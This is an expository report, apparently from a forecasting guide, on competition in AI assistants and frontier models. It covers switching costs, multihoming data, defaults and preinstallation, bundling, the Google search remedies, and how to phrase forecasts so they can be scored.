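A company that changes supplier incurs the switching cost once, while a company that multihomes keeps paying to maintain two suppliers but can easily move work between them. Both limit what a supplier can charge, but they show up differently in the data. A customer who changes supplier every six months never multihomes and is still hard to exploit. A customer who sends 2% of its requests to a second supplier counts as multihoming in most surveys, but this puts little pressure on its main supplier until the second one can take over the rest.

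Forecasters should ask what share of a customer's work could move to another product within a few weeks. Most studies measure something easier, such as whether a customer has ever tried a second product.

### Lock-in around voice assistants

Households had three main ties to a voice assistant. They had to register each lamp or thermostat, often through the assistant's own set-up process. They also created routines, such as a "good night" command that turned off the lights and locked the door. Linked music accounts were the weakest tie, because a service such as Spotify ran on several companies' speakers.

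A household that switches assistants might have to register ten devices again, at five minutes each, and rebuild six routines, at ten minutes each. That would take 110 minutes, worth about $37 if the family values its time at $20 an hour. Replacing 1.8 speakers, the average per owner in Voicebot's survey, at $50 each would add $90, for a rough total of $127.

Thompson's argument depended on appliances also tying their owners to an assistant, and most did not. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Commission's preliminary findings on the smart home were that about two thirds of devices used a "works with" connection, which lets an assistant on another device, such as a speaker or phone, control them. A manufacturer could join several of these programmes. The remaining third had an assistant built in, which tied owners to it more strongly.

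In December 2019 Amazon, Apple, Google and an industry group, the Zigbee Alliance, also announced a project to make smart-home products compatible, which became the Matter standard in 2022. The Commission doubted in its preliminary report that such standards could replace the companies' own technology beyond basic connections. Matter went somewhat beyond basic connections, since it defines common types of device and lets a household connect one lamp to several companies' systems, but it does not move a household's routines from one system to another. It also came too late to explain why Alexa had gained so little from lock-in by 2022.

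Many people used more than one assistant anyway. Judging by OC&C's 2018 figures, some homes had speakers from two companies, and anyone with an Echo and an iPhone had both Alexa and Siri without choosing to multihome.

Lock-in also has a limit, because customers can stop using a product without switching to another. A supplier therefore cannot charge them more than the product is worth to them. If the household above would lose only $20 a year in convenience by giving up voice control, Amazon could not charge it more than $20 a year, even though moving to Google would cost $127. A phone could do most of what owners asked of Alexa. Switching costs may have kept Echo speakers in kitchens, but they could not turn light use into revenue. They also did not keep out ChatGPT, because people could use it without removing their speakers.

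Frontier AI differs on this point, at least for business customers. Anthropic's revenue shows that customers value its models highly, so any lock-in would protect something valuable.

### Developers who buy model access

Switching should be easiest on OpenRouter, where a software developer can move to another company's model by changing a name in the request. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected the daily use of 249 models there from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and examined what happened when three new ones came out:

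- Claude 3.7 Sonnet took use from Anthropic's previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while rivals such as GPT-4o hardly lost any.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model from Google, soon overtook the models Fradkin compared it with, but their use did not visibly fall.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly but stayed behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens against Claude's $3, and scored 72.9% on a coding test on which Claude, without its extended reasoning, scored 60.4%.

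The last comparison looks like lock-in, but it is weak evidence that customers were stuck. Fradkin also considered that Claude might be better in ways the test missed. The data end less than three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and the first version on OpenRouter was free but limited each developer's usage. Other events in those weeks could also have affected the totals.

Fradkin also found that four popular apps, two for coding and two for chatting with fictional characters, each ran on a mix of models. But thousands of people can use one app, and each may use only one model.

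A larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), followed individual firms using OpenRouter data and records from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for July 2023 to June 2025. The share of Azure firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75% to just over 50%. Among firms that used several models in June 2025, most sent more than 90% of their usage to one of them. Demirer and colleagues concluded that most of these firms were experimenting and did not depend on several models.

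These figures count models, so they are a poor guide to how many suppliers a firm has. A firm that uses a large OpenAI model for hard questions and a small one for easy questions counts as multihoming, though it has one supplier. A firm that uses OpenAI's models on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud may appear in the Azure data to use only one model. The true share of firms with two suppliers could therefore be higher or lower than the share counted as multihoming.

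More recent figures from OpenRouter are similar. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median application sent all its tokens to a single model.

Yet customers on OpenRouter change models often. The ten most used models in December 2025 processed about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had been released by February 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that a model version loses share within the applications that use it, rather than because those applications disappear. The typical application therefore seems to use one model at a time and to replace it often. Some replacements come from the same supplier, as with the two Claude versions, so turnover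 among models overstates turnover among suppliers.

A weak response to price doesn't prove lock-in, because customers can ignore a cheaper offer even when nothing prevents them from taking it. Demirer and colleagues studied open-weight models that several companies host. The buyer gets the same model from each host, and OpenRouter can redirect requests automatically, so switching takes almost no effort. Yet a host that cut its price by 10% gained only about 12% more use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* used more detailed data and found an even smaller effect, which was statistically insignificant after controlling for the model, date and host. Buyers may care more about speed and reliability, or may not check prices every day.

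OpenRouter's customers are not typical of businesses, though. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and predicts that large companies with tested systems will move more slowly. The turnover on OpenRouter is therefore close to the fastest a forecaster should expect among businesses.

### Companies with agents built around one model

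A company that switches the model behind its insurance claims agent has other things to move as well. Burnat and Davidson's *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) lists workflows, prompt libraries, fine-tuning (further training of a model on the company's own examples) and other connected software. Staff who have learned which claims the old model tends to misread also have to learn this again for the new one.

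Intermediary software lowers some of these costs. Besanson notes that programs such as LiteLLM give a company one interface to many suppliers' models, but that a product built around one model's features or fine-tuning can still depend on it. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper, reports that companies use several suppliers at once, probably because earlier technologies had locked them in.

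Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on model access and would have to pay $1 million to move its agents to an equally good rival model. The company gains from moving only if it saves more than $1 million before it has to move again. If it expects to stay with the rival for a year, the rival must be more than 10% cheaper. If it expects to stay for six months, its current provider would charge only $5 million for that period, so the rival must be more than 20% cheaper.

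required discount = moving cost ÷ (yearly spending × years of use)

A company would have to pay part of the cost of moving even if it stayed with its present supplier. When that supplier releases a new version, the company has to rerun its tests, adjust its prompts and check the results before it upgrades. If moving to the rival costs $1 million and the company was about to spend $400,000 on an upgrade anyway, moving costs only $600,000 extra.

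| Time with the new supplier | Discount needed if moving costs $1 million | Discount needed after subtracting $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10% | 6% |
| 6 months | 20% | 12% |
| 3 months | 40% | 24% |

The company can subtract from its switching costs only work that it would have done anyway and that is also useful for the rival's model. Test cases work for both models, but prompts rewritten for the new Claude may not suit Gemini. Customers who would have stayed on the old version have nothing to subtract, and Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet came out.

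Frequent releases give customers regular occasions to compare suppliers at a lower extra cost, but they also shorten the time a rival's advantage lasts, which raises the discount the rival must offer. Market shares should therefore move most around new releases and when suppliers withdraw old versions. Stable shares between releases are not proof of lock-in.

Switching costs probably do not explain most of the premium for closed models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. A company that cut its $10 million annual bill by 90% would recover a $1 million moving cost in about six weeks. If it counted only one year of savings, moving would have to cost $9 million for switching costs alone to keep it from moving. Other possible causes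 of the premium include better performance on work that benchmarks do not measure and customers' trust in the supplier.

A company can also pay to keep a second supplier ready. Suppose that maintaining a tested version of its agent on a rival's model costs $150,000 a year and reduces the cost of a sudden move from $1 million to $200,000. The current supplier could then overcharge by only about $200,000 a year, rather than $1 million, before the company gained from leaving. The spare version is worth having even if the company never uses it. A survey of spending would show almost no multihoming, although the second supplier is holding prices down.

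#### How openness can keep customers or help them leave

Suppliers can influence switching costs by choosing how much to publish. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) models this choice over two periods. An established developer sells access to its AI model to a company that adapts it into an application. A rival developer arrives in the second period, and the company chooses between them. The established developer sets its fee and its openness, meaning how much it publishes to help others inspect and adapt its AI model.

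Openness has two opposite effects. Published tools and documentation make the first model cheaper to adapt, so the company does more with it and gains know-how that applies only to that model. The same published material also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. If η is the first developer's openness, Q is how much the company adapts and uses the model in the first period, and k is the strength of learning, the company stays when:

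k × Q ≥ η

The left side is how much the company's know-how saves it, and the right side is how much the published material would save it with the rival.

In the model's main numerical example, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and openness runs from 0 to 1.5. Three values of k lead to three different strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate:

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First fee | Openness | Use in first period (Q) | What the company does |
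|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Leaves |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Stays |

With weak learning, the developer can't profitably keep the company as a customer, so it publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. With stronger learning, it publishes much less to make leaving harder. With still stronger learning, it cuts its fee and publishes more again, because heavy use builds enough know-how to keep the company despite the openness. A forecaster who treats openness as proof that customers are free to leave would be right in the first case, Harvest, and wrong in the last, Dominate.

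The model assumes that the two developers' models are equally capable and that the company considers only its present profit. In practice, a much better rival could outweigh years of know-how. The result also depends on the know-how being specific to one model. If much of it carries over to the rival's model, the first developer finds it harder to keep the company as a customer. To measure this, Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then asking them all to adapt both models to new tasks at the same quality. If the experienced teams also save time on the rival's model, lock-in is weaker than it appears.

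Switching costs can affect a system's safety as well as its price. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a company checks its supplier's system for harm less often when it cannot credibly threaten to leave, and the supplier then spends less on preventing harm. In their worked example, reducing the switching cost from 9 to 1 on the model's scale lowers the probability of harm from 37% to 27%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a supplier can exploit lock-in without changing its prices.

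### Consumers with stored memory and history

Consumers can open a second chatbot in a minute, and many have. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population of users. Four in five had tried a second assistant. In the previous month, 85.7% had used ChatGPT and 77.4% Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. Across all eight assistants in the survey, the figures add up to an average of 2.9 assistants used per person that month.

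People relied on far fewer assistants. When Zou asked which one they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, only 43% named more than one. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of people, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. But Claude was the main assistant for a third of those who used AI for coding, which suggests people choose a second assistant for particular jobs.

Awan and colleagues found more multihoming in their survey of enthusiasts, 53% of whom used at least three assistants. Of the 21 respondents who had switched to Gemini as their main assistant, 18 came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had switched to Claude. These samples are small, and ChatGPT had the most users to lose. The results show that some enthusiasts leave the market leader, but they don't measure how often this happens.

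An assistant may be harder to leave if it stores a user's past conversations, uploaded files and a memory of their facts and preferences. Zou argues that this raises switching costs but does not measure by how much. Respondents rated how much switching costs explained their choice, and Gemini's main users gave the lowest rating, 2.9 out of 5. That does not suggest strong lock-in, at least for them, although people may not notice what they would lose until they try to leave.

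ChatGPT has offered memory since 2024, and its share of web visits has still fallen. This decline also does not show that memory does little to keep users from leaving. Because most people use both ChatGPT and Gemini, Gemini's share can grow a great deal without anyone giving up ChatGPT or the history stored in it.

Since many consumers pay nothing, a chatbot's owner is more likely to exploit lock-in through advertising or looser privacy than through price. In an experiment in Zou's survey, people chose between imaginary subscriptions. On average, they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers and $11.20 to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations. The first figure comes to about $78 a year, so a supplier that adds sponsored answers should lose anyone who can switch to an equally good assistant without them for less than that. People often say they would pay more than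 they really would, so the true threshold is probably lower. Zou works at Profound, a company with a commercial interest in AI assistants, though the survey does not obviously favor any one assistant.

How much a user can take to another assistant depends on what the current one has stored. A short list of preferences is easy to copy and paste. Customised assistants, permissions to use other accounts and months of corrections are much harder to move. EU data protection law gives people the right to receive the data they have provided to a company in a form other software can read, but the right does not clearly cover what the company has inferred about them. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to offer continuous transfer of users' data, but the requirement does not yet apply to ChatGPT.

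Portability may also help less with memory than it did with toll-free numbers. A phone number works the same way with any phone company, but notes one model wrote for itself may be of little use to another. Agents could widen this difference. Someone who has taught an agent which bills to pay, which colleagues to answer first and when to ask permission faces a problem closer to the insurance company's than to a chatbot user's.

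Viard's study suggests measuring this tie when an assistant makes it easier to export memory. A researcher could check whether the people with the longest histories start to leave faster than new users do. If they do, their stored history was holding them. If nobody's behaviour changes, either the history mattered little or the export did not carry over what people valued, and a follow-up survey of those who tried it could help show which. Simply comparing long-standing users with new ones would not measure the tie, because people who like a product stay longer whether or not it stores anything.

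## Weighing defaults, preinstallation and cross-subsidy

Defaults affect people who never chose a product, while switching costs keep people with one they have settled on. The company that controls a device picks the product, and anyone who doesn't mind it or never gets round to changing it stays with it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all put their own assistants on devices they controlled, which is a large part of why forecasters expected them to control access to customers too.

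### What a default is worth

The best evidence comes from web search, where Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android phones. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with American desktop users in spring 2024. They recruited people from a paid survey panel, asked them to install a browser extension that recorded their searches, and randomly assigned them to groups. They followed 1,461 people for two months. About 96% used Google at the start, and the table shows the results.

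| What the researchers did | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to search | No payment | About 1% |
| Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it | No payment | 2.5% |
| Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 73% | About 40% |

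Asking people to choose did almost nothing, because most Google users believed they preferred Google. But a third of those who were paid to switch to Bing kept it when the researchers asked them to choose two weeks later, with no payment at stake. The two groups differed only in their experience of Bing. In an exit survey, two thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected. Google's default therefore works partly by keeping people from finding out what the alternative is like.

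The last group shows the effect of inattention. Of those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that changing back was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep it.

Many people hardly care which search engine they use, but a minority care strongly. An offer of $1 was enough to give Bing 31% of a group's searches for two weeks, but $25 raised that only to 74%.

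Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results. They found that the cost of switching was negligible, but that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice at all. Suppose that 20% of people would pick a certain product if they thought about it. The model then implies:

Share if it is not the default: 66% × 20% ≈ 13%

Share if it is the default: 34% + 13% ≈ 47%

The default adds 34 percentage points regardless of the product's quality. In a fuller simulation that lets people learn about Bing, making Bing the default on every browser raised its share by 39 points. It also left consumers $73 a year worse off on average, because many who strongly preferred Google never switched back. A choice screen on Chrome, Google's browser, raised Bing's share by only 1.3 points. Starting everyone on Bing and showing the choice screen later cut Google's share by 15 points and left consumers about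 as well off as before.

The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were younger and better educated than most Americans, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. One of the researchers has consulted for Google in litigation, and three have worked at Microsoft's research arm, so any bias could be in either direction.

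### Entering a market with a bundle

A company that controls a device can use defaults to protect a product in a market it already holds, and can use the same control to enter a new market. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) describes how a company can copy the main functions of another firm's platform and bundle them with a product that the other firm's customers already use. In 1998 RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for software that played audio and video over the internet. Microsoft added its own player to Windows at no extra charge, and did the same with the server software that media companies needed. Microsoft's player was not much better, but RealNetworks quickly lost customers.

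An example adapted from their analysis shows why this works. Suppose 100 people each value an operating system at somewhere between $0 and $100, spread evenly, and value a media player in the same way, with no link between the two. Two companies each sell one of the products for $50, and each has 50 customers. The operating system's owner then adds its own player and sells only the pair, for $100. Someone who values the system at $80 and the player at $70 would gain $20 by buying only the rival's player and $50 by buying the bundle. The rival keeps only the 25 people who want a player but value the system at less than $50.

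The rival has lost half its customers, even though the bundle costs as much as the two products did separately. If the bundle's price stays at $100, the rival does best by cutting its price to about $33, which brings in about $1,480, compared with $2,500 before the bundle.

According to Eisenmann and colleagues, bundling a complement, such as a media player for a computer, works best when the same people use both products. Bundling a partial substitute requires large savings from making the two together, since customers won't pay much extra for overlapping functions. Bundling an unrelated product works best when the two products share both customers and costs.

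They also collected 42 real cases. In four, the newcomer largely displaced the established firm, as happened to RealNetworks and the Netscape browser. In 30, the newcomer entered the market but the established firm held its position, and in eight the attempt failed or was going badly. Google accounts for five of those eight, including its attempts against YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. The cases are not a random sample, and the verdicts date from 2010. That July, they still counted Blockbuster's earlier move into DVD rental by mail as a successful entry, two months before Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy. Still, one in ten is a more sensible starting probability for a bundle displacing its target than the RealNetworks case alone suggests.

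The price calculation also matters less when the competing product is free. Google search was free to Windows users no matter what Microsoft added to Windows, so Microsoft could only hope that they would find its own search more convenient or not bother to look for another.

### Cortana and the reach of preinstalled assistants

If preinstallation explains who used which assistant, most of each assistant's users should be on its owner's devices. Siri and Samsung's S Voice fit this pattern, but neither ran on other companies' phones, so testing the explanation requires assistants that people could also install elsewhere.

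Alexa's users were mostly on Amazon's own devices. In the 2017 figures used earlier to measure concentration, about 25 million Americans used an Amazon speaker each month, while 2.6 million used Alexa on a smartphone, and many of those probably owned an Echo.

Cortana is the harder case. Microsoft put it on every Windows 10 computer, but Windows phones had almost disappeared. Microsoft told developers in May 2017 that Windows 10 ran on 500 million devices and that more than 140 million people used Cortana each month. Cortana had 0.7 million users on American smartphones, including any remaining Windows phones. Its reach was therefore large on devices Microsoft controlled and tiny on those Apple and Google controlled. Microsoft also arranged with Amazon that year to let users reach each company's assistant through the other's, which would have put Cortana on the Echo.

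The 140 million figure overstates how much people talked to Cortana. Windows 10 built Cortana into the taskbar search box, so people could come across it when they only wanted to open a program. Microsoft also made web searches from that box open in its own browser and search engine, but Google's share of American searches kept rising.

The difference between reach and use is clearer on phones. In May 2017, Siri had about 59 times as many American users as Cortana but only about five and a half times as many hours of use, because the average Cortana user spent far longer with it. Most people who had Cortana on a phone had installed it themselves, while Siri's users included everyone who had tried the button on their iPhone. Preinstallation brought Siri many users who had little interest in it.

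Being the default helped Bing a lot but Cortana little, probably because people search the web every day anyway, and the default search engine gets those searches, whereas they don't have to talk to a computer. A default can redirect an existing habit far more easily than it can create one, and the forecasts for voice assistants depended on people forming a new habit.

### Why owners kept paying

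Amazon lost billions of dollars a year on its devices, and the other owners charged nothing for their assistants. Keeping its assistant running made more sense for each company as a whole than for the assistant as a business.

One reason was insurance against people asking an assistant instead of typing into a search box, because whoever ran the assistant could send the questions elsewhere. Suppose a search business earns $50 billion a year, and its owner sees a 10% chance that a rival's assistant will take a fifth of that. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so it is worth the owner spending up to that amount each year on an assistant that removes the risk, even if the assistant never earns anything. The same reasoning explains why Google would want an assistant on phones that already used its search engine.

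Siri was a feature of an expensive phone, and Apple could spread Siri's cost over every iPhone sold. When Windows phones failed, Cortana lost much of its purpose for Microsoft.

Amazon wanted its devices to increase shopping, and it used a measure called "downstream impact" to credit them with the extra spending. This can easily overstate their effect. A family that buys an Echo and joins Prime in the same month may spend $300 more that year because of the free delivery. Counting revenue instead of profit overstates the benefit further. If Amazon kept 5% of each extra sale as profit, covering Alexa's projected fixed costs of $4.2 billion for 2021 would take $84 billion of shopping that would not have happened without Alexa. That is $840 for each of 100 million households.

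Forecasters can therefore learn little from an assistant's losses about when it will close. Several companies can run unprofitable assistants for years, which keeps the market less concentrated than it would be if each assistant had to cover its own costs. The assistants disappear when their owners' priorities change. A better early warning is a fall in the value of whatever the assistant protects, or a new product that protects it better, as Copilot did for Microsoft and Gemini for Google.

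### Gemini on Android

Google is now distributing Gemini with the methods that put its search engine on phones. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September is Judge Mehta's ruling on what Google must do about its search monopoly. It describes a three-year contract with Samsung that began in January 2025 and extends automatically for a fourth year. Google pays Samsung a fixed monthly sum, a bounty for each device activated in the US, and a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue. In return, Samsung must preinstall the Gemini app and make Gemini respond to a long press of the side button and to the wake words.

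Samsung is still free to offer other assistants on the same phones, but the best positions are already taken. Perplexity, a smaller AI company, persuaded Motorola to preload its app, but the app did not get a place on the home screen or a wake word.

Judge Mehta extended the remedies to generative AI because chatbots had begun to compete with search, and he did not want Google to carry its dominance from one to the other. For six years, Google may not:

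- sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app
- make a licence for its app store depend on a phone maker also installing any of these products
- make payment for one of them depend on the placement of another
- require a partner to keep one of them in place for more than a year in return for payment
- stop a partner from also offering a rival's search engine, browser or AI product.

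The parties then disagreed about what counted as an AI product. Google wanted a narrow list, while the government's definition was wide enough to cover AI features in Google's photo and email services. In a further *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 5 December, the judge chose products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics.

Google is still allowed to pay to be the default, however. The court thought that banning payments would seriously harm phone makers and browser developers who rely on the money. It also declined to order choice screens, which it said had not been shown to increase competition among search engines. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports the judge on choice screens, but it also suggests the payments matter a great deal. Even if a default comes up for renewal each year, it applies to every phone sold that year, and Google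 can outbid a company such as Perplexity every time. The rules do let a rival with money, such as OpenAI or Microsoft, buy a good position on some phones.

Both sides appealed. Federal enforcers asked the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State enforcers argued that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding itself, arguing that it competed on merit. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A ban on payments would be a good reason to lower a forecast of Gemini's share on phones,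 and a win for Google would be a reason to raise it.

Google's advantage comes partly from its contracts and partly from developing Android. The court described AICore, a part of Android that runs AI models on the phone itself and supports only Google's own small model. Other developers can still work with phone and chip makers to run their own models, but an expert witness thought that a manufacturer might not want to add a second system beside Google's. The judge refused to add a general ban on Google favoring its own products. The European Commission's July 2026 decision goes further by requiring equal access for rival assistants.

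Equal access does not give rivals equal exposure. Someone whose phone opens Gemini when they hold the side button may never learn that another assistant could open that way instead. If the European rules come into force in mid-2027 and few people switch, that will not prove they prefer Gemini, just as Google users' failure to choose Bing did not prove they would dislike it.

An assistant's owner can also favor its own services after the user has chosen the assistant. Besanson uses the term "routing bias" for when the assistant sends a request for a hotel or a map to its owner's service although another would do better. A rough comparison of four companies, using assumed values for many of the inputs, suggests that Google and OpenAI have the most to gain from this bias.

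### Gemini inside Siri, and Alexa+ inside Prime

Apple's AI agreement with Google reverses the direction of payment in their search deal, in which Google pays Apple to be the default in the Safari browser. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple would build its own models on Gemini under a multi-year agreement. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for this. The companies also said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud.

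Apple keeps its customers, the Siri name and the right to decide what Siri does with a request. It can also change supplier when the agreement ends, as it did when it moved Siri's web results from Google to Bing and back. Google gets revenue from a large buyer, but not a default under its own name, and it may learn little from the requests if they stay on Apple's systems. The deal makes Google a more important supplier of models, but does not give it the kind of control over iPhone users that Schmidt once feared Apple would have over search.

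It is also unclear how the American rules would apply, because they limit contracts for distributing Google's own products, and Siri is Apple's. Under an earlier arrangement, Apple began building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024 in return for a share of revenue.

Amazon's approach is closer to a classic bundle. When it announced Alexa+ in February 2025, it priced the service at $19.99 a month but included it at no extra charge with Prime, which then cost $14.99 a month, so nobody had a reason to buy Alexa+ alone. Such a bundle can take subscribers from a rival. Suppose a Prime household values a $20 chatbot subscription at $30 a month, and Alexa+ would provide $15 of that value. Without Alexa+, the household gains $10 a month by subscribing to the chatbot. Once Alexa+ comes free with Prime, the chatbot adds only $15 of value for $20, so the household cancels.

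Bundling an AI model costs more than bundling a media player. An extra copy of Windows Media Player cost Microsoft almost nothing, but every reply from a language model uses computing power, so the heaviest users cost the most to serve. If 50 million Prime members each used $1 of computing a month, Amazon would spend $600 million a year. Such bundles therefore favor companies with cheap chips or large profits from other products.

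### ChatGPT without a device

ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people although OpenAI owned no phone, operating system or browser. The court cited OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. It also cited Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025, which put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion, Meta AI at over 200 million and Gemini at 140 million. Meta had put its assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google had Android, yet their two assistants together received less than a third as many queries as ChatGPT. These figures are hard to reconcile with the theory that a company must own the device to win.

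ChatGPT did something new that people wanted, so they went looking for it. It faced no competing default, because no earlier product did the same job. An expert witness told the court that most ChatGPT queries, at least in the data he had seen, came from desktop computers, where defaults are weakest because anyone can open a website in a few seconds.

Good products have also lost for lack of distribution. Neeva built a search engine with AI but could not get enough distribution, and left the market. Microsoft believed that adding AI to Bing had closed the quality gap with Google on desktop computers, but no new distributor chose Bing as its default. Both companies were asking people to change an existing habit, while OpenAI was offering a new one.

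OpenAI also had outside help. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in it, and once ChatGPT was popular, OpenAI made distribution agreements with Apple, T-Mobile and others. It has released its own browser and bought a hardware company, which suggests its managers do not expect popularity alone to protect it.

ChatGPT's early lead is therefore weaker evidence about the next few years than it seems. Using a chatbot is now a habit, and the leading models are much closer in quality than they were in 2023. Being the default helped Google greatly in search under the same conditions. Gemini's gains so far could come from better models or from Google's control of Android.

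Google began replacing the Assistant with Gemini in September 2026, and the change could show whether being the default takes business from ChatGPT or just gives Gemini the light use that Siri and Cortana had. If some phones switch months before others for technical reasons, a researcher could compare how much their owners use ChatGPT before and after the switch. The researcher would need to count only questions that people would otherwise have taken to a chatbot, leaving out timers and music.

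## Writing a forecast that can be scored

People can score a forecast if those who disagreed about it beforehand would agree, after the deadline, on whether it came true. Few of the 2010s forecasts about who would control access to customers pass this test. A forecaster of frontier AI can do better by taking five steps in order:

1. State the claim, with its measure, its data source and its date.
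2. Choose reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to the present one to give a starting probability.
3. List the mechanisms that could make the claim true or false, and give each a probability.
4. Name early signs that would change those probabilities, and say when to check for them.
5. Score the result after the deadline and publish the score.

### A bet on speech that nobody settled

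In 2019 the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty bet on whether speech would become the standard way to use intelligent assistants. Their bet appeared in *The AI Bookie*, a column in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The column's editors, including Welty, wanted researchers to make predictions that anyone could judge when they came due.

People speak several times faster than they type on a phone, and they can talk while cooking or driving. But most people read faster than they listen, a spoken list of options is hard to remember, and few want to dictate private messages on a train. These arguments don't settle how much people would have to use speech for it to be the "standard", so the bettors needed something they could count.

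Device sales and user counts were poor measures because neither shows how often people talk to their devices. Aroyo and Welty chose minutes of speech per device, with a deadline in 2025. This measure reflects how much people talk, but it also has faults. If a household talks to its speaker for ten minutes a week and then buys a second one, its figure drops to five minutes per device although nobody talks less. Someone also has to decide whether phone calls count.

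The bigger problem was that only companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google could count the minutes, and they did not publish the counts. *Betting on bets* (Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, 2021) mentioned the bet but gave no data and no result. Nobody seems to have published a settlement since the deadline passed.

Public figures allow a rough answer for Alexa devices. Alexa's billion interactions a week came to about ten per device. If a request takes five seconds to say, people spoke to each device for less than a minute a week, while many people spend hours a day on a phone. On that evidence, speech was nowhere near the standard, but the figures leave out dictation on phones and spoken conversations with chatbots, which may have added many minutes by 2025.

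The editors' general method for judging bets was to count the papers at major AI conferences that supported each side. That count can show what researchers believe, but not how long people talk to a smart speaker. Welty and colleagues also explained why they had collected only three full bets in about three years. Each took months to write, researchers got little credit for them, and one of the two bettors was bound to be publicly wrong. Still, writing out the terms was useful because it often changed what the two sides disagreed about, and sometimes their positions.

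### Stating the claim

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet that an AI model would be able to draw complex scenes correctly by June 2025. To pass, a model had to get at least three of five fixed prompts right. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes how he declared victory within months, based on images from a Google model. An independent evaluation then found those images insufficient. Two later models also fell short before ChatGPT passed in 2025, which settled the bet. Alexander's early claim of victory failed because the terms were fixed and someone else judged the result.

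Forecasting websites write more specific questions. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) specified the ranking, the column to read, the date, the approximate hour and how a tie between two companies would be handled. Small differences in wording can decide a result. When Time magazine named the "Architects of AI" its person of the year, the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi ruled that bets on "AI" had lost, 404 Media reported. People had spent more than $6 million on that option on Polymarket alone.

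Suppose the question is whether one firm will hold over 60% of US consumer chatbot use at the end of 2028. "Use" has to become a number first, and the choice of number can decide the answer:

| Measure of US use | Period | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of web visits to seven chatbots | October 2026 | 62.9% |
| Share of clicks from chatbots to other websites | December 2025 | 75.9% |
| Share of desktop chatbot visitors who visited ChatGPT | March 2026 | 76% |
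| Share of adult chatbot users who ever use ChatGPT | February 2026 | 90% |
| Share of all the chatbots that adults say they use | February 2026 | 38% |

The web visits are Similarweb estimates compiled in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). The clicks are from the analytics company Statcounter, as reported in CI Web Group's *AI Chatbot Market Share in the United States (Dec 2025–Jan 2026)* (2026). The desktop figure is 33.86 million visitors to ChatGPT out of 44.4 million in all, according to Comscore (2026).

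The last two rows come from the same survey. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, and The Next Web (2026) reported from the same survey that 49% had used any chatbot. So 44 ÷ 49, or 90%, of chatbot users had used ChatGPT. But many people use several chatbots, so the percentages for all seven in the survey add up to 116. ChatGPT's share of that total is 44 ÷ 116, or 38%.

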